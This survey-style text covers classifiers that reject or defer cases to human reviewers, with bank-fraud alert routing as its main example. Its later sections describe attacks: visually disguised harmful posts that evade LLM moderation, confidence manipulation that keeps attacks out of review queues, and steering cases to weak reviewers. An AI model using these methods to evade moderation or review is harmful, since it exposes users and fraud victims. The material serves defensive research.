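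A classifier that can reject inputs faces a trade-off between error on ordinary inputs and error under attack, however cleverly the rejected region is chosen. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove this for two classes, whatever the attacker does, in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*. If the boundary between the labels stays fixed and the rejected region grows, the error on ordinary inputs rises because some that were labeled correctly now get no label. The error under attack falls because some manipulated inputs that were labeled incorrectly are now rejected too.

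In this proof, rejecting an ordinary input counts as an error equal to a wrong label, and rejecting a manipulated one counts as no error. Neither assumption suits a security team, whose analysts have to spend time on a review in both cases.

An evaluation that doesn't penalize a classifier for rejecting manipulated inputs can also hide a serious weakness. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) found one in CCAT, an earlier method, when they tested it on handwritten digits. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of ordinary digits and had 75.50% robust accuracy against brightness changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for 99.30% of the digits, a change of 0.02 or less could trigger a rejection. A car with such a classifier might repeatedly prompt its driver for help with signs it could have read, and an attacker could use the same weakness to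 overwhelm a team of reviewers.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called the total robust loss, which charges for these rejections. A wrong label costs 1. Rejecting an input that the attacker has changed by a distance r costs an amount between 0 and 1 that never increases as r grows. The loss on an input is the highest cost that an attacker can cause with a change of up to ε, and the total robust loss is the average over all inputs. The charge for a rejection can take different forms:

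- With a step, a rejection costs 1 if r is at most some fraction of ε, and nothing beyond that.
- With a ramp, it costs (1 − r/ε)^t, where a larger t makes the charge fall faster. If t is 2, rejecting an input changed by a quarter of the maximum costs 0.75², or about 0.56.

When only the rejection of unchanged digits was penalized, CCAT had a loss of 0.245. When the penalty also covered digits altered by up to 5% of the maximum change, its loss rose to 0.994, almost the worst possible.

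Chen and colleagues also built a method that runs a quick search around each input and rejects it if the label changes nearby. This approximates the rejected strip along the boundary. Its loss on the same digits rose only from 0.096 to 0.097. On small photos, with changes of up to 8 steps, its loss was 0.429, compared with 0.500 for the best alternative. Even with this method, the attacker could get a wrong label or a needless rejection for more than two in five photos.

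The strip is most useful when attacks push inputs only slightly past a boundary. Suppose every photo lies at least 6 steps from a boundary, the attacker can move it by up to 8, and the classifier rejects anything within 2 steps of a boundary. A change of less than 4 steps leaves the photo outside the strip on the correct side, so the classifier labels it correctly. A larger change can move it at most 2 steps past the boundary, where the classifier rejects it. Without rejection, the attacker could get a wrong label for any photo less than 8 steps from a boundary.

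Penalizing refusals less for larger changes to the input makes sense if those changes make the right label harder to determine. It is less suitable for measuring analysts' workload, which doesn't shrink as the changes grow.

### Rejecting manipulated inputs or likely mistakes

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* that a classifier should reject inputs it is likely to get wrong, whether or not anyone has manipulated them. For an ordinary classifier, this differs little from rejecting manipulated inputs, because most attacks on it succeed. But a classifier trained on manipulated examples with their correct labels gets more than half of manipulated small photos right, and rejecting every manipulated photo would throw away those correct answers.

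Rejecting the inputs with the lowest confidence does little to remove the mistakes. In one test, Pang and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier would reject at most 5% of the photos it had labeled correctly. Under attack, an ordinary classifier got 0.22% of all photos right and 0.18% of those it accepted. A classifier trained on manipulated examples got 54% of all photos right and 57% of those it accepted.

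The same test gave 89% for the second classifier when it used what Pang and colleagues call true confidence, the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Among inputs whose top label has a probability above 50%, true confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. It is above 50% when the top label is correct, because it is then that label's probability, and below 50% when the top label is wrong, because the correct label can then have only part of the remaining probability.

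Computing true confidence requires knowing the correct label, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate that confidence. They prove that the estimate also separates right answers from wrong ones if it is accurate enough on the inputs in question and the classifier's ordinary confidence is high enough. An attacker can look for inputs where the estimate is poor.

Manipulating a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label, but in security, manipulation is also evidence of an attack. The sender of a harmless email has little reason to look for wording that fools a spam filter. Signs of manipulation are most useful when a message gets a low spam score, because the filter can block high-scoring messages without a review.

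### Do people see through the changes?

People should be able to label manipulated photos correctly, because researchers normally keep the changes too small to affect what a person sees. Text is harder to change without anyone noticing, since replacing words leaves visible traces and may also alter the meaning.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested how 378 people judge altered reviews. They ran nine published word-replacement attacks on classifiers that label film and business reviews as positive or negative, and kept only the altered texts that fooled the classifier. Each participant read five altered texts and five originals in mixed order, none longer than 50 words. For each text, they chose a sentiment and said whether they thought a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

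The participants judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals, and their suspicion rose with the number of changed words. They gave the right sentiment for 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The attacks clearly affected them, but they did much better than the classifiers, which had got every altered text wrong. For two of the nine attacks, participants were right only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

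Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that these attacks would be less effective in practice than in tests on classifiers. Fake news has to convince its readers, and it will fail if they misunderstand it or suspect that a machine has garbled it. That is reassuring when the reader is the target, but an analyst who misunderstands a message may make the wrong decision about whether to release it.

Real analysts would also see a far smaller share of altered texts than the participants did. Half of the texts in this part of the study were altered. If only one in a hundred were altered, and people judged them equally well, fewer than 3% of the texts they suspected would really be altered.

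A smaller study found that people were less suspicious. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) asked graduate students in machine learning, who probably know more about such attacks than most people, yes-or-no questions about 250 passages, 167 of them altered. The students also said whether they thought someone had manipulated each passage.

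| | Altered passages | Unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Judged manipulated | 29% | 6% |
| Unsure | 17% | 12% |
| Question answered correctly | 74% | 85% |
| Average confidence in the answer | 75% | 90% |

These altered passages had fooled a classifier, but the students gave the right answer for about three quarters of them.

All of the altered passages came from an attack called TextFooler, which was also one of the nine attacks in the larger study. People in that study suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, more than twice the students' rate. Much of the difference may be due to how many words were changed. The attack could replace at most 10% of the words in a passage in Raman and colleagues' experiments, while some texts in the larger study had up to 40% of their words replaced. If the number of changes does explain the difference, an attacker can get past more readers by changing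 fewer words.

TextFooler showed the opposite pattern. It lowered the students' accuracy by 11 percentage points, but people in the larger study judged the sentiment of its texts almost as well as that of the originals. A review usually contains several clues to its tone, but a single changed word can reverse the answer to a factual question, so analysts who have to check a payment amount or an account number may be easier to mislead than these sentiment results suggest.

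Looking for signs of alteration would be a poor way to review messages. Suppose an analyst blocked exactly the messages that looked manipulated, with the students' rates of 29% and 6%. Under the costs in the first section, a review would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was between 1.1% and 2.3%. With the larger study's rates, the range would be 1.0% to 3.3%.

### Harmful text that never reaches a reviewer

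Some attacks fool moderation software even though people can easily see what is wrong. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) study posts that combine harmless text with a harmful message and make the message stand out visually to readers. Moderation systems mostly process a post as a sequence of words and word fragments, so they lose much of what a reader sees on the screen.

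Yang and colleagues tested this on 370 people in two rounds. In the first, 120 participants compared different ways of presenting the same message, and the researchers kept the 21 of the 108 that were easiest to recognize. In the second, 250 participants looked for harmful content in posts and typed out what they found. The researchers checked these answers and found that people fully recognized the harmful message in 80% of cases on average, ranging from 72% to 92% depending on the presentation.

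The participants had been warned that they might see harmful language, so people scrolling through their feeds would probably notice less of it. The results are more relevant to professional reviewers, who also expect harmful content. In separate surveys with the same warning but only harmless text, respondents reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so the warning did not make people suspect everything.

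The moderation systems did far worse. Yang and colleagues tested thirteen, including commercial services and older language models such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o flagged 98.5% of hateful messages in plain form, but only 4.4% in the presentation that people recognized most easily. With this presentation and one attempt per message, no system in the main comparison detected more than 17% of any type of harmful content. When the attacker could try up to three presentations, detection fell below 1%.

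A reviewer with a 20% miss rate and a 3% false-alarm rate would be very useful here, but few of these harmful posts would reach one. Yang and colleagues describe how platforms usually let software screen every post first and may escalate those it can't classify confidently. Posts that the software confidently rates as safe go straight to the public. Suppose the software escalates 5% of these harmful posts and passes the rest. Reviewers who recognize 80% of the harmful posts they see would stop 4% of the total, and perfect reviewers would stop only 5%.

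Yang and colleagues tried different thresholds for flagging a post on two services that report a score, but even the best settings gave little protection. They found retraining on examples of the attack more promising, but it requires access to the model and careful design for each task.

A platform could also send reviewers a random sample of the posts that its software has passed, since an attacker can't avoid random selection by getting a low score. But such messages are rare. If one passed post in 10,000 contained one, a reviewer who recognized 80% of them would have to read about 12,500 posts on average to find one.

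## Bank fraud alerts shared among a limited team of reviewers

A bank's fraud team can review only so many alerts a day, and its members are good at different things. One reviewer may be quick to spot a stolen identity, while another is better at recognizing a customer whom a scammer is coaching over the phone. The cost rule in the first section treated the analysts as one person with fixed error rates. A bank with several reviewers also has to choose which alerts to leave to the machine and who should review each of the others.

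### Where a human helps most

Learning to defer trains a model to hand over cases according to how well a given human would decide them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the problem for one classifier and one human. For each case, a component called the rejector picks which of them decides. If all mistakes count equally, the loss of the whole system is

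L = P(the classifier decides and is wrong) + P(the human decides and is wrong).

The best rule is to hand a case to a reviewer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every handoff, so its decisions depend only on the classifier's confidence.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier assesses two payments. The first goes to a shop that opened last week. The classifier is 55% sure it is legitimate, and a reviewer, who has no more information, would be right 57% of the time. The second goes to a long-standing supplier whose account number has just changed. The classifier is 85% sure it is legitimate, but a reviewer can phone the supplier and would be right 98% of the time.

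A reviewer with unlimited time should review both payments. If there is time for only one, the reviewer should choose the supplier's, even though the classifier's prediction is much less certain for the shop's. Reviewing a hundred payments like the supplier's would prevent 13 errors on average, compared with two for a hundred like the shop's.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rejector together, so that the classifier can concentrate on the cases that the human handles badly. Their example has two groups of cases and a classifier too simple to fit both. Trained alone, the classifier fits neither group. If the human is always right about the larger group, joint training lets the classifier fit the smaller one and leave the larger one to the human.

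This specialization is risky for a bank. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that such a classifier does worst on the cases it normally hands over. If reviewers are off sick, it has to decide those cases itself. Alves and colleagues therefore train the classifier separately, on all the alerts.

### Assigning alerts under caseload limits

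Most of Alves and colleagues work at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Their method, DeCCaF, handles applications for new bank accounts in four steps:

1. An alert model scores every application and flags those above a threshold. The others never reach a reviewer.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each flagged application is fraudulent.
3. A model of the reviewers estimates how likely each of them is to decide each alert correctly. One model covers the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input, because a single person's record may be too short to learn from.
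4. A solver takes a batch of alerts, such as one day's, along with each reviewer's caseload limit. It searches for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions.

The limits enter only in the last step, so the bank can change them every day without retraining anything.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time to review one of four alerts, and the classifier decides the other two. The table shows how likely Ana, Ben and the classifier each are to be right.

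| Alert | Classifier | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| 3 | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 90% | 92% | 85% |

Ana is the best choice for every alert but can take only one. If the bank goes through the alerts in order and gives each to the best option still available, Ana gets alert 1. The classifier gets alert 2 because it is more likely than Ben to be right on that alert. Ben gets alert 3, and the classifier gets alert 4. The expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.70 + 0.58 + 0.90 = 3.13.

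The best assignment gives alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana, for a total of 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.55 + 0.90 = 3.25. Ana would do slightly better than Ben on alert 1, but only she can improve on the classifier for alert 2. Alert 3 stays with the classifier because neither reviewer would do much better, even though the classifier's confidence is lowest on that alert.

The example counts all mistakes equally. To account for unequal costs, Alves and colleagues weight fraudulent applications more heavily than legitimate ones when they train the models. For a single alert, the option with the highest weighted probability then costs the least. But maximizing the sum of these probabilities across alerts does not exactly minimize the total cost. If a missed fraud costs about 18 times as much as a wrongly rejected application, the same gain in weighted probability saves about five times as much on an alert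 with a 50% chance of fraud as on one with a 5% chance.

### Six scenarios with simulated reviewers

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public collection of one million synthetic account applications, modeled on anonymized real ones. About 1.1% are fraudulent. They set the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. At the 5% setting, the model caught only 52% of the fraud in later months, so even perfect reviewers would have missed the rest.

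The experiments also used three cost settings, in which a missed fraud cost about 3.5, 18 or 88 times as much as a wrongly rejected application. This made six scenarios, each with its own team of nine simulated reviewers. The training data held about 2,900 past decisions per reviewer, with only one reviewer's decision on each alert. In the test, the classifier and the nine reviewers each handled about a tenth of the alerts.

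The comparison included four simpler policies. The bank could reject every flagged application, let the classifier decide them all, or assign the alerts at random to the classifier and the reviewers. The fourth policy was an earlier method of learning to defer, which fits a separate model to each reviewer and gives each alert to the highest-scoring decision-maker that can still take more.

The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 25 variations in training history and caseload limits.

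| Legitimate applications flagged | Cost ratio | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One alert at a time | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.63 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.04 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 ± 0.2 | 11.13 ± 0.04 | 10.2 ± 0.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
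| 15% | 18 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 ± 0.1 | 3.55 ± 0.03 | 3.19 ± 0.03 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 5.23 ± 0.08 | 4.85 ± 0.09 |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario, between 6% and 15% below the method that assigns one alert at a time. In the first scenario, it effectively tied with random assignment, beating it in only 14 of the 25 variations. In the other five scenarios, it beat each alternative in at least 19 of the 25.

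At the highest cost ratio, the model of the reviewers did worse than chance at ranking how likely they were to be right. DeCCaF still did well at the 15% alert rate. Alves and colleagues note that a system can still gain by choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier, whose estimates were more reliable.

The researchers attribute DeCCaF's advantage to modeling the whole team together. But unlike the earlier method, DeCCaF also assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

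### What simulated reviewers can establish

Simulation lets researchers compare assignment methods on the same alerts with known reviewer errors. Real data for this are scarce. *FiFAR* (2023) found no public dataset for learning to defer in financial fraud, so it introduced a dataset of synthetic bank fraud alerts with decisions by 50 simulated analysts.

The simulation can't show how much a real bank would save. Alves and colleagues created each reviewer's decisions by flipping some of the correct answers. The chance of a flip depended on the details of the application and the alert model's score, with different weights for each reviewer. The reviewers therefore had distinct strengths, which a model given the same information could in principle learn. Alves and colleagues also checked that each reviewer was right on many alerts that others got wrong.

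Real experts may overlap much more, as they did in the malware game described earlier, and choosing among them would then help less. Real reviewers can also phone customers, and the models have no access to those calls. Real reviewers get tired, whereas the simulated ones were as accurate on their last alert as on their first. No simulated fraudster adapted to the system.

The researchers also chose how well the reviewers would perform on average relative to the classifier. Random assignment beat the classifier by 13% to 19%, so this result can't show whether human reviewers are better than classifiers. Comparing ways of assigning the same reviewers is more useful, though that comparison is also limited because each scenario had only one team.

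### Alerts that expire

DeCCaF limits the number of alerts per batch, but some alerts can't wait for the end of the day. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, settles transfers within seconds, and the sender's bank can't reverse them. Victims can apply to get their money back, but in 2025 this recovered only 9% of the value of accepted claims, mostly because the money had already been moved. A bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and the transfer goes through if nobody has decided by then.

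*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with six analysts who typically spend about six minutes on an alert. When the team's hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts expired before anyone decided them. Scheduling the same number of hours to match when alerts arrive cut this to 2%.

The best policy also depended on team size. With six analysts, a rule with fixed thresholds for review and blocking lost less money than a rule that sent fewer alerts to review as the queue grew. With three analysts, that advantage disappeared. Each new case takes time from those already waiting, which is also why *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of handing over a case as changing with the queue.

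Zeimarani and colleagues had no public measurements of reviewing time or accuracy, so they chose values for both. They assumed that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, where an unfamiliar device may reveal the thief, but only 55% of scams in which the customer authorizes the payment. They also assumed that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate transfers. Under the costs in the first section, review would be worthwhile up to about a 10% chance of fraud for a possible takeover, but only up to about 4% for a possible scam. Above those limits, the bank should block the transfer without review.

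### The risk of an error and the value of a review

These differences in accuracy also affect which alerts analysts should review first. Suppose unreviewed transfers go through, and the bank can review either 1,000 possible scams, each with a 10% chance of fraud, or 1,000 possible takeovers, each with an 8% chance. The possible scams are more likely to be fraud, but with the accuracy assumed in the Pix simulation, reviewing the possible takeovers would stop 68 frauds, compared with 55 for the possible scams.

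Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this distinction on answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They built 720 answers, half of them wrong, and compared two ways of choosing which to review. The first ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The second multiplied that likelihood by how easily a reviewer could correct the error and how serious it was. A wrong number is easy to fix if the right one is in the source table, but it may be unclear how to fix a claim that is too broad.

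A budget of 20% allows 144 reviews, so at least 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) must go unreviewed. Sorting by risk left 60.5% of wrong answers unreviewed and sorting by review value left 60.0%, so neither ranking could have done noticeably better.

The two rankings selected almost the same number of wrong answers, but the source material made about 43 of them correctable when sorted by risk and 102 when sorted by review value. Park and colleagues also measured how many wrong answers would remain if reviewers fixed every correctable error selected. The share was 88.1% when sorted by risk and 71.6% when sorted by review value.

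When Park and colleagues weighted errors by seriousness, the share that the second ranking left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%, because the errors that were easiest to fix were also the least serious. A fraud team could make the same mistake by clearing many small, simple cases while a large, difficult one expires.

Park and colleagues wrote the errors themselves and set the scores for correctability and seriousness by hand. Raising the inputs to the correctability score by 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale was enough to remove the advantage. Their measure also gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer that the reviewer can't correct. In fraud review, stopping the payment is often enough, so a bank would have to measure how often its reviewers reach the right decision on each kind of alert.

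A reviewer's chance of being right also depends on the information they have. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both the expert and any extra information to obtain for that expert. In fraud detection, further details of a transaction might correct one reviewer's mistake but be useless to another who already knows the pattern.

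### Decisions that nobody recorded

A model of the reviewers needs records of their past decisions. Many methods of learning to defer require every reviewer to have judged every training case, which would mean nine reviews of each alert in a team of nine. DeCCaF needs only one review per alert, but its records cover only the applications that the alert model flagged, so they don't measure how well reviewers would judge the others. If the bank later lowers its alert threshold, the model will have to extrapolate to the newly flagged applications.

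The bank also may not know which payments were fraudulent, because fraud can take weeks to come to light and the bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes having analysts check a random sample of all cases, including those the machine would otherwise decide alone. The machine may then approve or block a group of cases only if recent checks show that its error rate for that group is low enough, and all other cases go to an analyst.

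The checks take time from the same analysts that automation is supposed to free. Deng simulated the checks on a dataset of online payments, with a three-day delay before each result.

| Cases chosen for random checks | Cases needing any human review |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

If there are too few checks, the bank lacks the evidence to automate, so analysts have to decide more cases. Past a certain rate, more checks add more work than the extra evidence saves. The best rate was different in Deng's other datasets.

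Average workload can also be misleading. In a simulation using card payments, analysts had to review 46% of transactions on average, but all of them in at least one in twenty hours. Deng also proves that old checks can't guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast fraud changes, so the bank has to choose an upper limit for that rate in advance.

Other researchers have tried to train these systems with fewer human decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a way to choose which experts to consult on each training case, instead of consulting all of them. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) estimate the missing decisions from the recorded ones during training. They tested this on images by removing known decisions and measuring the effect on accuracy. On one set of everyday photos with two simulated experts, accuracy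 averaged over all ways of splitting the work between classifier and experts was 75.4% with complete records. With 70% of the decisions missing, it fell to 67.7% with a standard method and 71.2% with theirs.

Nguyen and colleagues also let the user limit each expert's share of the work. Without limits, the system sent 46% of a set of medical images to the best of three experts, who was right 99% of the time. Dividing the human work evenly cut that expert's share to 26% and lowered overall accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. The real loss of accuracy may be smaller, because these figures don't account for the best expert making more mistakes when overloaded. On another set of images, dividing the work evenly improved accuracy, because the people who did best on the training images did not do best on the test images.

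The method needs a separate model of each expert, which takes a lot of resources for large teams. It has not been tested on fraud, and Nguyen and colleagues leave changes in an expert's skill over time to future work.

Assigning alerts by skill can also distort the records it depends on. A reviewer who gets the hardest alerts will make more mistakes than colleagues with easy ones, and a manager who compares error rates may mistake the best reviewer for the worst. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every reviewer some randomly chosen alerts. This allows a fair comparison and provides new training data as people's judgement changes, but each random alert takes up reviewer time that the solver would have assigned elsewhere.

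## Attackers who aim at the escalation rule

An attacker who knows that doubtful cases go to an analyst can try to control which cases look doubtful. One aim is to keep an attack out of the queue so that nobody examines it. If the system chooses between reviewers, the attacker may try to steer a case to the one most likely to miss the attack. An attacker can also trigger so many alerts that the analyst reaches the real one too late to act.

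An attacker may need less disguise to avoid a review than to change the detector's verdict. Under the costs in the first section, and with the analyst who misses 30% of attacks, a phishing email with p = 1.5% goes to review even though the detector already rates it as probably harmless. To keep the email from an analyst, the attacker only has to bring p below 0.57%.

### Making a classifier confident in its mistakes

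Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, tested an attack that changes a classifier's confidence but none of its labels. The attack raises confidence in inputs the classifier labels wrongly by moving them away from the boundary between two labels, and lowers confidence in inputs it labels correctly by moving them closer. If a change would push an input across the boundary, the attack makes the change smaller. Accuracy stays the same, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

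A network called EfficientNet correctly labeled 77.67% of a large collection of photos both before and after the attack. But after the attack, it mislabeled almost all of the 20% of photos on which it was most confident.

The attack also defeated SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which inputs to reject. One version accepted 78% of a set of small photos and mislabeled 0.67% of those. Under attack, it accepted the same share, but the error rate among accepted photos rose to 8.29%. The network mislabeled 6.46% of all the photos, so it now accepted nearly all the photos it mislabeled. The attack's changes to the photos averaged about one brightness step out of 255, while many tests of manipulated photos allow changes of up to 8.

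These attacks used full knowledge of the network. Galil and El-Yaniv also tried one in which the attacker could see only the labels EfficientNet assigned and used other networks as stand-ins. This attack raised EfficientNet's error rate on accepted photos, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds, from 7% to 30%, but the changes to the photos were about eleven times as large as in the full-knowledge attack on the same network.

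The attacker in the experiments had more control than most real attackers have. The attacker could alter every photo and knew all the correct labels. People who send phishing emails know which of their own messages are attacks, but they usually can't alter anyone else's. They could still make a detector more confident that their own messages are harmless.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish overconfidence attacks, which let a case skip review, from underconfidence attacks, which create unnecessary work for reviewers. They tested only overconfidence attacks. In one experiment, they mixed 600 photos of familiar kinds with 900 from another collection. Before the attack, the classifiers tended to reject the unfamiliar photos first. After the attack changed the unfamiliar photos by up to 8 steps, several methods rejected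 the familiar ones first. A quarantine for unfamiliar files could fail in the same way if an attacker can make a new file look typical.

Combining several networks into an ensemble is not a dependable defence. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles harder to mislead than a single network, but Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust of the methods they compared.

The evidence on adversarial training, which trains a classifier on manipulated examples with their correct labels, also conflicts. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a network trained this way and found little protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it does protect confidence estimates. They find that it narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach with a small change to an input.

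Both findings could be right, because they measure different things. Adversarial training makes a classifier less confident overall, which may bunch its scores together. A small shift in those scores could still rank wrong answers above right ones. A security team would need to test how often attacks cross the thresholds it uses. Random checks of the cases the detector passes would also help.

Attackers already do a simpler version of this. Malware authors who revise their programs until no antivirus product flags them also keep those files away from analysts. The attacks that change confidence without changing any label come from laboratory tests on photos.

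### Disguise when the detector can abstain

A rule that sends borderline cases to an analyst changes how much disguise an attacker needs. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models this as a game in which the defender first announces which inputs the classifier will accept, block or abstain on. Each sender then chooses whether to disguise an input, with a penalty that rises with the size of the change. A sender gains 1 if the classifier accepts the input and nothing if it blocks or abstains. The defender loses 1 for a wrong label and c for an abstention.

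Alkarmi and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier, the best abstention rule never leaves the defender worse off than having no abstention rule. The defender can always choose a rule that never abstains, and senders then behave exactly as they would if abstention did not exist. The best rule must do at least as well as that one.

Their main example shows how abstention can help. Inputs have values spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are harmless. Suppose senders find it worthwhile to shift a value by up to 1. Without abstention, senders shift every attack between −1 and 0 up to 0, and it gets through. These attacks are a quarter of all inputs, so the average loss is 0.25.

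If the defender now abstains between −1 and 1, with a loss of 0.4 per case, an attack would have to shift by more than 1 to get through, which is no longer worthwhile for the attacker. The attacks between −1 and 0 stay where they are and the classifier abstains on them, for an average loss of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

That figure depends on everyone between 0 and 1, including harmless senders, shifting up to 1 to avoid the abstention region. Suppliers who send ordinary invoices probably wouldn't know how. If they don't shift, the classifier abstains on them as well and the loss doubles to 0.2, which is still better than 0.25.

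The theorem covers only the best rule, and a bad rule can do harm. If the defender abstained on everything between −2 and 2, the loss would be at least 0.3. To find the best rule, the defender has to know how common each kind of input is and how much attackers can disguise their inputs. Both are hard to measure, and disguise gets easier as attackers' tools improve.

Abstention can also lead to more disguise. If senders can shift a value by up to 3, the best rule lowers the defender's loss from 0.5 to 0.35. But attackers' total disguise rises by a quarter, because some now shift further to get past the abstention region. If senders can shift a value by more than 4, the loss is 0.5 with or without abstention.

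Two other assumptions fit security poorly. In the model, an attacker gains nothing when the classifier abstains, but an analyst who misses 30% of attacks would let those through even if the attacker had not disguised them. The penalty for abstaining is also the same however many cases the classifier declines. In a real team, it rises with the length of the queue, which an attacker can increase.

The proof would still hold with both changes, as long as the defender could choose never to escalate and could predict how attackers would respond. We can therefore learn little from it about whether a particular company's escalation rule helps, which depends on the analysts' accuracy and on how close the company can get to the best rule.

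### Steering a case to the wrong reviewer

In a learning-to-defer system, attackers can also target the rejector, which decides who handles each case. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that train the classifier and the experts first, then train the rejector to choose among them.

They tested two kinds of attack, both limited to small changes to the input. An untargeted attack tries to send the case to anyone except the best decision-maker. A targeted attack tries to send it to a particular expert, who may be the weakest. The attacker could also have a financial motive if the expert is a partner who receives a fee for every case.

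The untargeted attack uses the correct answer and the experts' mistakes, which few outsiders would know. The targeted attack needs less information: the rejector's scores and which expert to aim for.

Montreuil and colleagues also built a defence, SARD, which trains the rejector to keep the differences between its scores for the possible decision-makers stable when an input changes slightly. For each input, training searches for the small change that shifts these differences most, and adds a penalty proportional to the shift. A heavier penalty makes the rejector harder to manipulate, but may also make it less responsive to real differences between cases.

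*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to systems that train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In these systems, one small change to the input can cause a wrong label, a bad deferral or a needless one. The table shows the whole system's accuracy in percent. The targeted attack on the two-stage system aimed at a deliberately weak expert, while the targeted attacks on the one-stage systems aimed at a randomly chosen label or expert.

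| Test | Method | No attack | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, photos of 100 kinds | Standard | 72.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| | SARD | 67.0 | 49.8 | 64.8 |
| One-stage, photos of 10 kinds | Standard | 82.7 | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| | Defended | 75.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| One-stage, medical skin images | Standard | 83.4 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
| | Defended | 81.8 | 71.1 | 80.7 |

The standard two-stage method remained fairly accurate (54.4% and 45.4%) when the attack targeted either of the two stronger experts. Most of the damage from a targeted attack therefore depended on having a weak expert to target. A bank could limit this risk by not letting its least reliable reviewers make final decisions on costly cases.

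SARD also resisted attacks well on two other tasks. In predicting house prices, attacks raised the standard method's typical error from 0.17 to as much as 0.41, but SARD's only to 0.18. In finding objects in photos, the untargeted attack cut the standard method's score from 44.4 to 9.7, and SARD's from 43.9 to 39.0.

On the photos of 100 kinds, SARD lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 32.6 under the untargeted attack. If all mistakes count equally, SARD does more good than harm only when attackers manipulate more than about 15% of inputs, which would be unusual in security. If a mistake on a manipulated input counts fifty times as much as any other, as a missed attack did in the first section, that threshold falls to about 0.35%.

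SARD's guarantee depends on how well its classifier and rejector are trained. If the classifier's average loss is within a of the best possible and the rejector's training loss is within b of its minimum, the whole system's loss under attack is within a + kb of the best possible, where k is a constant that depends on the training loss. This requires a rejector flexible enough to represent any routing rule. The proof is for a training loss that is hard to minimize. SARD instead minimizes a smoother loss that is never lower, so the bound still holds, but even perfect training may not bring the bound to zero.

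This guarantee compares the system's average loss with the best achievable, which may itself be high, so a bank could not use it to show that a given case will reach the right reviewer. It covers only changes up to a set size and assumes that these changes don't affect the experts' answers. That assumption may hold for a photo with slightly altered pixels, but the experiments on reworded text showed that people can be misled too.

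The guarantee for the one-stage method has a similar scope. Its measure of loss lets the attacker use a different change for each possible outcome at once, but a real attacker can send only one version of an input, so the measure overstates the danger. The defence also takes much more computation to train, because it searches for a harmful change for every label and every expert. With ten labels, three experts and ten search steps for each, every round of training would take about 131 times as much computation as ordinary training.

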